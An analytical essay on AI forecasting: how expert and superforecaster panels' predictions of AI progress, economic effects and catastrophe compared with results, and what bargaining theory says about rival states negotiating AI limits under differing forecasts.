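The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43% in 2026. More people now agree on the most likely level, which suggests some convergence within the groups. But the average expert gave that level only a 35% probability, with 24% on the level of agriculture, 11% on the level of the rise of humans, and 30% on levels below "technology of the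 century".

### Forecasts that results overtook

The panel's forecasts of near-term abilities have been too low. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, already matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. The top quarter of superforecasters had forecast at least 60% by 2030.

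The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hard set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and between them had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecaster who treats this as a fivefold improvement on the best earlier model would assign the score a different likelihood ratio from one who treats it as two more problems than the earlier models had solved between them.

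Something similar happened with METR's measure of software tasks. The May result for Mythos was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the best result when the survey opened, 1.5 hours. The median expert expected AI to reach 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. After the May result, 8 hours was less than one and a half doublings away. If progress on this measure continues at anything like its recent pace, all three dates are too late, though the superforecasters' date is the closest.

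In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they now expect AGI three years earlier than the experts. In May and June 2026, the median superforecaster also gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. However, in the late 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts still tended to expect more progress. The superforecasters on the panel may also differ from those in the tournament, so we can't tell how much of the shift comes from people changing their minds.

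Forecasts of catastrophe do not seem to have risen in the same way. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event of the same size in 2026, the expert medians were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. A forecast allowing for both would normally fall between those numbers, and so below 12%. Progress since 2022 has been faster than either group expected, so one might have expected this forecast to rise. The comparison is rough because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists. The typical expert may also have come to see progress as faster but less dangerous, as some of the concerned participants did in 2023.

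The panel expects the pace of progress to matter most, proportionally, in the near term. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, more than a tenfold difference. By 2050 the figures were 1% and 5%.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive did not meet the question's condition, and the question stayed open. Forecasters who expected an early restriction could reasonably feel nearly vindicated, while those who expected a later one could point to the question's rules. The latter group had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom step in before it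 comes out, which is close to what the US government did.

Panelists agree most on questions with a long, consistent record. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025 and had barely changed in a decade. In most groups and under most scenarios, the median forecast for 2040 was between 5.5 and 5.6, even with rapid AI progress. Panelists explained their forecasts by noting that the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and recent inflation had hardly changed the figure.

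### Forecasters who had expected more

The results that surprised the panel fell short of what some other forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo, the Carlsmith reviewer, belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in 2025. In it, AI takes over first the programming and then the research at a leading AI company. In mid-2026 the group compared the scenario with events and estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It judged the early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, to be accurate, but found little sign that China was concentrating its AI projects and resources, as a later chapter describes.

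The panel and the AI Futures Project had therefore missed in opposite directions, so their forecasts would get closer if each side adjusted toward the results. These results make agreement much easier than the incident reports discussed earlier, because both sides agree that a higher number means faster progress. But the adjustments need not be symmetrical. In the latest quarter, the AI Futures Project's dates became slightly earlier even though events were running behind its scenario, partly because it had replaced its method.

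The group and the panel also forecast different milestones. The group's first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of the group's forecasters gives a 60% chance of this before January 2030, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down. The panel's definition of AGI is much more demanding, and its forecasters have to allow for any delays. Someone could consistently expect the automated coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2045. The dates people quote from these sources differ by twenty years partly because they refer to different milestones.

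The group now bases its forecast mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, and we can follow the arithmetic. Call the current speedup *U*, so that *U* = 2 means programmers work twice as fast. The simplest version of the method assumes that *U* − 1, the gain over unaided work, doubles at a fixed interval *D* until the speedup reaches the level *V* that corresponds to an automated coder. Then

$$\text{months remaining} = D \times \log_2\frac{V-1}{U-1}$$

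Kokotajlo's estimates are *U* = 2, *V* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

His value for *U* combines sources that differ a lot. A METR study found speedups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, though employees may overrate their own company's tools. The method gives 33 months with *U* = 1.2 and 13 months with *U* = 4. Two forecasters who accept the same formula and know both studies can therefore differ by 20 months, depending on whether they put more trust in experiments or in people who use the newest systems every day.

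The survey data suggest that the gain doubles about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo uses five months because he partly defers to other researchers he respects, who think the doubling time is longer. Deferring like this is easier within a group whose members already trust one another's judgment.

### Disagreement about progress and about effects

The panel's experts remain far apart on many questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. Profession explains little of the disagreement. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, about 8% of the comparisons showed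 a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of the variation comes from disagreement. Imagine picking an expert at random and then picking an outcome at random from that expert's own forecast. The outcome can vary because the expert is unsure and because another expert would have given a different forecast. For variance, the standard measure of spread, the two parts add up exactly:

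$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of the experts' average forecasts}$$

Across all the questions, each part was about half of the total. Experts are about as unsure individually as they are divided collectively.

Karger and colleagues divided the variance further to reach their result that economists disagree mostly about AI's effects. Economists gave a low, a middle and a high forecast for growth in general and for growth if AI progress is rapid. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of answers, then used each economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what he must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They dropped answers that didn't fit together. Finally, they pooled all the curves and divided the variance into four parts. These were the results for growth in 2030:

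| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The second and fourth rows show disagreement, which makes up only about a sixth of the total, and nearly all of it is about effects. For growth in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 19.4% of the variance and disagreement about pace for 0.3%. Disagreement is larger for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. Economists' different views of effects account for 39.7% of the variance in those forecasts, and their different views of pace for 0.2%. Among the AI company staff and policy researchers, those figures are 61.7% and 0.7%.

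Economists disagree about the pace of AI progress, but this explains little of their disagreement about growth. The bottom quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and the top quarter gave it 20% or more. The typical economist expected growth in 2030 to be 3.3% with rapid progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 2% with slow progress. Rapid progress therefore adds about one percentage point, so two economists who differ by 13 percentage points on its probability would, for that reason alone, differ by about 0.13 points on growth. Economists differed much more on what growth would be if progress were rapid, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

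The result depends on that one-point effect. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters who think rapid progress would bring growth of 8% and 6%, compared with about 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects only 3%. So among people who agree that powerful AI would transform the economy, the dispute is about when it will arrive. This may be why Cunningham, whose 2025 analysis the study disputes, concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

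The method also hides some disagreement about pace, because it treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario and so counts any dispute about which is more likely as a dispute about effects. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. If growth is 0.6 points lower under slow progress than under moderate progress, that range would produce a difference of about 0.26 points. This is twice the effect of disagreement about rapid progress, but still small compared with the one-point gap between the lower and upper quartiles of overall growth forecasts. Economists may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, and the researchers take this consistency as a sign that the problem is small. The survey also displayed historical growth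 figures prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts toward past growth rates.

In February 2026 the institute gave a shorter version of the questions to its standing panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the original study, which began collecting answers in October. But the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, and the forecast assuming rapid progress was 3% on the panel and 3.3% in the original study. Different economists answered each survey, so the higher probability may reflect who answered as well as what had happened in the meantime. If it does reflect recent results, those results changed what economists think AI will be able to do but not their view of the economy.

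### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. (The total of 172 is higher than the 59 questions mentioned earlier, presumably because many of them had several parts or dates.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that happened. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

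| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio for the claim that the experts had the better view of AI progress. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so someone who began with even odds between the two views would end up more than 98% sure that the experts had the better one.

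That conclusion is far too strong, because we can multiply likelihood ratios only when the results are independent, and these were not. All four depend on how well AI systems reason about language and mathematics, and much the same advances in building and training large models improved all of them. A forecaster who learned in 2023 that the MATH score was surprisingly high would have raised her forecasts for the other three.

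Suppose, as an extreme case, that both groups thought AI progress would be either fast, in which case all four results would happen, or slow, in which case none would. The superforecasters' 9.7% would then be their probability of fast progress, and the experts' 24.6% would be theirs. Seeing all four results would favor the experts by only 2.5 to 1, the same as seeing one. The true ratio is probably between 2.5 and 65, and closer to 2.5 if a single wave of progress produced all four results.

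The four results are also a selective sample, because in all of them AI did better than nearly everyone expected, which favors whoever forecast more progress. The 38 questions include others on which expecting more change was a mistake. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts overestimated climate technology by more than the superforecasters did, and underestimated AI by less. One explanation is that AI experts understood AI. Another is that specialists of all kinds expect their own field to change quickly, and AI happened to do so.

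Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

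Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits these rules. Their success gives some support to the skeptics' habit of assuming that the world changes slowly, though that habit failed most clearly on the AI questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so an outsider would have done better to combine the two groups than to pick a random member of either. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat extending the trend.

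### What a good record can settle

The people who forecast best from 2022 to 2025 do not agree with one another about 2100. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy rankings with their forecasts of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

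Skill at short-range forecasting may still help with long-range questions. The ranking is based on 38 questions, many with unsurprising answers, so it is partly luck, and that luck pulls any correlation toward zero. There were also at most 169 people to compare, so a real correlation of 0.15 could easily have gone undetected. For now, nobody can use the scores to argue that either the skeptics or the concerned are right about catastrophe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is similarly unclear whether their skill transfers to other kinds of questions.

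More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some of those answers will be much weaker evidence than people expect. One such question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favor of the experts. If he doesn't, it is 99/91, or about 1.09, in favor of the superforecasters. That outcome would barely vindicate the superforecasters, because the experts also thought it was likely.

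How quickly results can separate two forecasters depends on how unsure each one is compared with the distance between them. Suppose two forecasters use bell curves of the same width, with centers *d* standard deviations apart, and one of them is right. A typical result then favors that one by a ratio of about

$$e^{d^2/2}$$

If one economist in Karger and colleagues' study forecasts 2030 growth one standard deviation above the group's average and another forecasts one standard deviation below it, *d* is about 0.9, because disagreement is only about a sixth of the variance. The growth figure will then typically favor the better forecaster by only 1.5 to 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about twelve independent results of this kind, and 2030 will provide only one. On an average question for the panel, where Murphy and colleagues found uncertainty and disagreement about equal, *d* is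 2 and the typical ratio is about 7, so three independent results would be enough. The panel should therefore be able to identify the better forecasters of AI progress within a few years, but identifying the better forecasters of AI's economic effects may take decades.

Even if we could identify them, their record would help only a little with catastrophe. Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to the tournament's AI experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and its superforecasters, who put it at 2.13%. Her starting estimate is about 7%. If she thinks people who are right about AI progress are equally trustworthy about catastrophe, and treats the four results as favoring the experts by 2.5 to 1, she moves to about 9%. At the inflated 65 to 1, she moves to just under 12%, and reweighting the two groups can never take her above the experts' 12%. If she thinks the records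 don't carry over to catastrophe, she stays at 7%.

Records are more useful for showing which path AI is on. By 2030 the panelists should know roughly whether progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, and forecasts that assumed a different pace will no longer matter. The experts will still disagree about what happens next. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt, but only some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Even accurate forecasts of test scores give very little information about how governments will respond to such warnings.

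## When differing forecasts prevent a deal between states

Two rival governments that want to limit AI will probably bring different forecasts to the talks, and the experience of the expert panels suggests that the difference will last for years. They can still make a deal if each prefers the terms to what it expects to get without them. Even with different forecasts, both can prefer the same terms if failing to agree would do them enough harm.

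### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide what is in dispute roughly as a war would and save the cost of fighting. His reasoning also applies to other costly contests, including a race to build the most capable AI.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a good worth 1, such as the advantages that advanced AI will bring. If they don't settle, they compete and one of them ends up with all of it. A puts its own chance of coming out ahead at *p* and expects competing to cost it *c*. Competing is therefore worth *p* − *c* to A, and A will refuse any smaller share. B puts A's chance at *q* and expects to pay *d*, so competing is worth 1 − *q* − *d* to B, and B won't let A have more than *q* + *d*. Some division satisfies both if *p* − *c* is no greater than *q* + *d*, which is the same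 as

$$p - q \le c + d$$

The bargaining range is the set of shares for A between *p* − *c* and *q* + *d*. The first two rows below are Fearon's examples, in which two people bargain over $100 and can each pay $20 to fight for all of it.

| A's forecast that A wins | B's forecast that A wins | Costs to A and B | Least A accepts | Most B gives A | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
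| 100% | 0% | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 70% | 40% | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 65% | 45% | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Just |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| 70% | 40% | 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Just |

Forecasts of 70% and 40% are 0.3 apart, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2, so there is no deal. If each side moves five points toward the other, the gap falls to 0.2 and both can accept a share of 0.55 for A. A deal is possible as long as the forecasts differ by no more than the combined cost of not settling.

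The fifth row shows that one side can be much stronger without making a deal harder to reach. An essay published by IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, likewise argues that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

Fearon measures costs in proportion to what is at stake. If a government decides that leadership in AI is worth twice as much as it had thought, the same spending on a race is half as large a cost relative to the stakes. To reach a deal, two governments that both believe AI will decide the balance of power for a century therefore have to agree more closely about who would win than two that expect AI to be one useful technology among many.

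In the last row, A thinks a race could end in disaster and puts the cost of racing at 0.3, while B sees no cost. A deal is then just possible, although their forecasts of who would win are as far apart as in the third row. So a worried state and a skeptical one can agree on limits without first settling their disagreement about catastrophe. But A gets only 0.4 of something it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning outright, so a government that expects to bargain has a reason to hide how frightened it is.

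The model also assumes that the states can divide the good as finely as they like. Being the first to build a decisive system may look impossible to share, but Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible, because states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another.

### Secrets and priors

Fearon mentions three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may distort their judgment, the world may be so complicated that analysts in different countries reach different conclusions about the same technologies, or one side may know something the other doesn't. He counts only the last, private information, as a fully rational explanation, because he assumes, as Aumann did, that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs.

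On that assumption, two states that told each other everything would reach a shared estimate, and any loss from competing, however small, would leave room for a deal. Fearon argues that they don't because a state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and may lose the use of its real strengths by revealing them.

His main example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the two sides were 45 points apart. Much of the gap came from things only the Japanese knew, including how good their army had become and what their excellent intelligence service had learned about Russian weaknesses. Japan had offered compromises and might have gained by sharing this information, but the Russians would have had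 no reason to believe an announcement that the Japanese army was better than it looked.

Fearon proves more generally that announcements carry no information when bluffing has no penalty. Suppose A is deciding how much to demand and B can first say how strongly it will resist. If A demanded less after hearing a tough statement, B would make that statement whether or not it was true. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says. In July 1914, German leaders discounted Russian warnings for this reason. The foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can show its resolve only by doing something a bluffer would be reluctant to do, and in a crisis those actions, such as mobilizing troops, can raise the risk of war.

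A government that claims its secret AI systems are years ahead is in the same position as the Russians in 1914, because its rivals have reason to doubt the claim. Letting a rival's experts test the systems would be much more convincing, but it might also show them how to catch up. When forecasts differ because of secrets, the obstacle to a deal is therefore what a government risks by proving its claims.

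Disclosure does much less if the states have different priors. Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models two nations that keep negotiating while they fight. Their reply to critics, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), stresses that the nations have different priors about which of them would eventually prevail. In such a model, neither side is hiding information that would settle the disagreement. Later disputes in the model are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. A plausible reason is that a long war gives both sides a great deal of shared evidence.

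Shared evidence can make a deal possible between two states even if their priors still differ. Suppose A and B have told each other everything they know, and A still puts its chance of winning at 70% while B puts A's chance at 40%. Evidence that they read the same way will leave A's estimate of the odds at 3.5 times B's, but the bargaining range depends on the gap in percentage points. A result that is four times as likely if A is going to win would move them to 90% and 73%, close enough for a deal if each would lose 0.1 by competing. An equally strong result in B's favor would move them to 37% and 14%, which is still slightly too far apart for a deal.

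### Whether two rational states can both expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Each side expects to do so well in a fight that it refuses terms the other would accept. Scholars have long disputed whether mutual optimism can lead fully rational states into war.

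*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that rational states can't go to war just because each is optimistic about winning. In its example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins, loses or pays. A 4 beats three of the six possible numbers, so suppose each player would agree with a 4 or better. Then a 4 can at best tie, so each should agree only with a 5 or a 6. But then a 5 can at best tie, so each should agree only with a 6. Two 6s would tie and both players would pay the fee, so they never play, whatever they roll.

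The general proof is close to Aumann's. Suppose there are circumstances in which both states would choose war over a settlement. When both know war is about to happen, it is common knowledge that one of these circumstances holds. Averaged over these circumstances, the two states' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of a settlement. War also does damage, so on average it can't be better than the settlement for both. The proof relies on the common prior, because both states have to average with the same probabilities.

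Fey and Ramsay show that the result holds even when leaders reason poorly in some ways, such as ignoring unpleasant news. Their main requirement is that either side can always choose a settlement, so war happens only if both choose to fight.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to that requirement. They use a model in which one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose, for example, that A doesn't know whether B is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and that fighting would cost each side 0.1. A strong B will accept a share of 0.6, and a weak B will accept 0.3. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if B is weak but has to fight if B is strong, which is worth only 0.2 to A. The low offer is better for A on average as long as A thinks the chance that B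 is strong is below 60%. War happens if A is optimistic in this sense and B is strong, and not otherwise.

Fey and Ramsay had already replied to this kind of example. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer 0.6 than fight, but the model's rules don't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may still be optimistic after a refusal if B could have more than two levels of strength. They also show that if A can always reopen the talks, B can never fight, so A never has to concede anything and B is stuck with a status quo that it likes less than war. In their view, Fey and Ramsay found no war because they used a model in which one state can impose peace on another. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay turned to models in which either side can start a war. They say that in these models war and mutual optimism can each occur without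 the other.

Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is more realistic for AI. Neither the United States nor China can stop the other from building AI systems by declining to compete, and the two already compete when they don't agree. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is still good advice for a government that thinks the disagreement comes from secrets. If a rival seems happy to race, that is evidence about what it has seen in its own laboratories, so the government should lower its estimate of its own chances.

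The dispute is mostly about states with a common prior. Fey and Ramsay accept that states with different priors may go to war, and show that such states behave like states that share a prior but make certain errors of reasoning. In *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005), a comment on Smith and Stam's model, they defend assuming a common prior but grant that models without this assumption are mathematically consistent. So if American and Chinese analysts read the same evidence and each conclude that their own country will win, neither side gives a reason to expect their optimism to disappear.

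### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

In Fearon's model, the states decide once whether to settle or compete, but real negotiators can also keep talking. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has studied how optimism affects negotiators who have different priors but no private information. In his models, one side is chosen at random in each round to make an offer, and each side may be too optimistic about how often it will be chosen. The right to make offers represents bargaining power in general, and the good the two sides are bargaining over loses some of its value each round.

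If there are only two rounds of bargaining, optimism can prevent an early deal. In a simple case from Ali (2006), two sides are dividing a good worth 1, and each is certain that it will make the final offer, which the other must accept or get nothing. If the good loses 10% of its value before the second round, each side expects 0.9 from refusing now. They can't both get 0.9, so they wait.

Yildiz (2003) proved in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* that two optimists will agree immediately if both will remain optimistic for long enough. Suppose each is certain that it will make every offer from now on. Whoever makes an offer must still give the other enough to accept, and the other is just as hopeful about later rounds, so it won't accept much less than half. This limits what either side can expect to gain by waiting. With the same 10% loss per round, each expects about 0.53 in the next round,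 which is worth 0.47 now. Those two claims add up to about 0.95, so the two sides can settle today.

This result is somewhat encouraging for states that see AI as a rivalry without an end. It is less encouraging for a state that expects one side to win for good at some point, because that point would work like the final round in Ali's example. The result also covers only two parties. Ali found that with more than two, even lasting optimism can delay a deal, though for less time than optimism that is about to fade.

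Two optimists can delay a deal for a long time when they expect to learn from events. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) points out that someone who believes he has the stronger position must also believe that events will probably show it. He therefore expects the other side to be persuaded and accept his terms, and he may find this worth waiting for. The other side expects him to be persuaded instead, so it waits too.

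Suppose two sides each expect to make 80% of the offers and expect the other to make 20%. Both hold these beliefs about as firmly as if they had watched ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the value of the good by 1%. Under his formulas, they refuse every offer for 11 rounds and then settle, having lost about a tenth of the value. Each expected the other's forecast to move about 30 points toward its own in that time. They can't both be right, and their forecasts are still 29 points apart when they settle. If they had held the same beliefs as firmly as if they had watched a hundred rounds, they would have agreed at once, despite the 60-point gap between their forecasts.

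The two sides settle once their learning slows, long before their forecasts agree. In the example, optimism does not become too small to matter, by Yildiz's measure, until round 584. Both sides can know from the start roughly how long they will wait and that the wait will be wasteful.

Yildiz's reasoning is discouraging for AI, because governments could learn a lot about the pace of progress in a few years. A government that expects AI systems to be doing most AI research by 2029 will also expect its skeptical rival to be much more worried by then, and easier to bargain with. The rival expects the alarm to have passed, so both have a reason to put off a treaty on the subject where evidence is coming fastest. Evidence about AI's economic effects will probably come much more slowly, so by the same reasoning, disagreement about them gives negotiators much less reason to wait.

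The model assumes that learning slows down steadily. That may not be true of AI, where each new generation of systems raises new questions, so the point where waiting stops being worthwhile could keep getting later. Yildiz also assumes that delay only shrinks the good being bargained over. When states are negotiating not to build a technology, delay may eliminate that good, because one of them may build the technology before they are ready to sign.

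The timing of the evidence also matters. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) shows that optimists put off agreement when they expect an event, such as an election, to correct their beliefs sharply within a short time. The launch of a major AI system on an announced date could have the same effect. But Yildiz (2004) found in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* that the rush to settle just before a deadline disappears if nobody knows when the deadline will fall and the parties can make offers very often. In *Waiting to Persuade*, he describes optimists who agree immediately because they expect to learn nothing relevant for a long time, though they would refuse the same deal once the learning began. Two governments may therefore find it easier to agree now on a danger they expect in the 2040s than on one they expect next year.

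### Agreements that depend on what happens

States that want to wait for an outcome can instead agree now on terms that depend on it. Suppose A, which relies on increasingly capable systems, will come out ahead if AI reaches some milestone by 2030, and B, which relies on using ordinary systems widely, will come out ahead if it doesn't. A thinks the chance of reaching the milestone is 80%, and B thinks it is 20%. If they compete, each loses 0.1 of the value of what they are dividing. A won't accept less than 0.7 of that value and B won't give A more than 0.3, so no fixed division is acceptable to both.

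Now suppose the two states agree that A gets 0.9 if AI reaches the milestone and 0.1 if it doesn't. Based on their own forecasts, A expects to get 0.74 and B expects to give up only 0.26. Both expect to do better than by competing, though neither has changed its forecast. The disagreement that prevented a fixed deal makes this one attractive, because each state takes the small share in the outcome it thinks unlikely.

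In practice the states would trade obligations more than shares. B could promise to accept strict limits and inspections if AI reaches the milestone, and A could promise to lift its export controls on AI chips if it doesn't. Each thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of having to keep its promise. Yildiz's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* supports the general idea. It finds that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can reach every division that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. When their beliefs differ, those divisions will usually depend on how events turn out.

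Such a deal needs a milestone that both sides will recognize when it comes. The forecasting panel's question about government restrictions stayed open because of its wording, even after the US government had intervened. A panel can tolerate that, but two governments with large obligations at stake would dispute the wording and need a judge whom both accept. A milestone such as "AGI" would not work. A score on a test that both countries run would be better, if neither could prepare its systems specially for it.

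The states can also influence the outcome they are betting on. A gains 0.8 if AI reaches the milestone, so the agreement gives it a reason to hurry. B has a reason to delay or hide any system of its own that would meet the milestone. The deal could speed up the race it was supposed to limit. Smaller stakes would reduce this problem, and so would a milestone that depends more on worldwide progress than on either state's laboratories.

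Secrets cause a different kind of failure. If A's laboratories had already reached the milestone in private, A would be eager to sign. B should therefore ask why A is eager, just as Alice should ask why Bob is willing to play, and refuse if it suspects a secret. Terms that depend on the outcome suit disagreements that remain after both sides have disclosed their evidence, and do not replace that disclosure.

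Finally, the losing side of the bet has to hand over what it promised, and the winning side has to settle for that. Fearon calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. States may be unable to make a deal that both would prefer because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. In the example, once AI has reached the milestone, competing is worth 0.9 to A, so A has no reason to break a deal that gives it 0.9. If the states had agreed on 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B, both would still have been glad to sign, but A would have broken the deal in 2030. If the milestone makes A so strong that it can win at almost no cost, A will keep only a deal that gives it nearly everything.

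This limits what such agreements can do about dangerous AI. They can bind the state that falls behind, since its rival can punish it for breaking them. The state that reaches the milestone first has the systems that most need limits, but by then it may be strong enough to ignore them. A treaty meant to restrain the leader would have to put safeguards in place beforehand that the leader can't easily reverse, such as inspectors inside its data centers or money it has deposited with a third country.

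## What rival states already assess together

Two governments that want a deal whose terms depend on a future result have to agree on how to describe AI before they can agree on what to measure. Governments have begun working on common descriptions in three places: an international report on AI safety, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and a dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. The participants could agree on facts about today's AI, methods of testing it, the range of possible outcomes, or the probability of each outcome. They have agreed on many facts but almost no probabilities, though whether two states can make a deal depends largely on the probabilities.

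### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries, including China, that nominated its expert advisers, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States is not on the list, although American experts worked on the 2024 version, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the new edition.

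American scientists and companies took part, although their government does not back the report. Several of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The Chinese government backs the report, but the list of reviewing companies includes no Chinese AI developer. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

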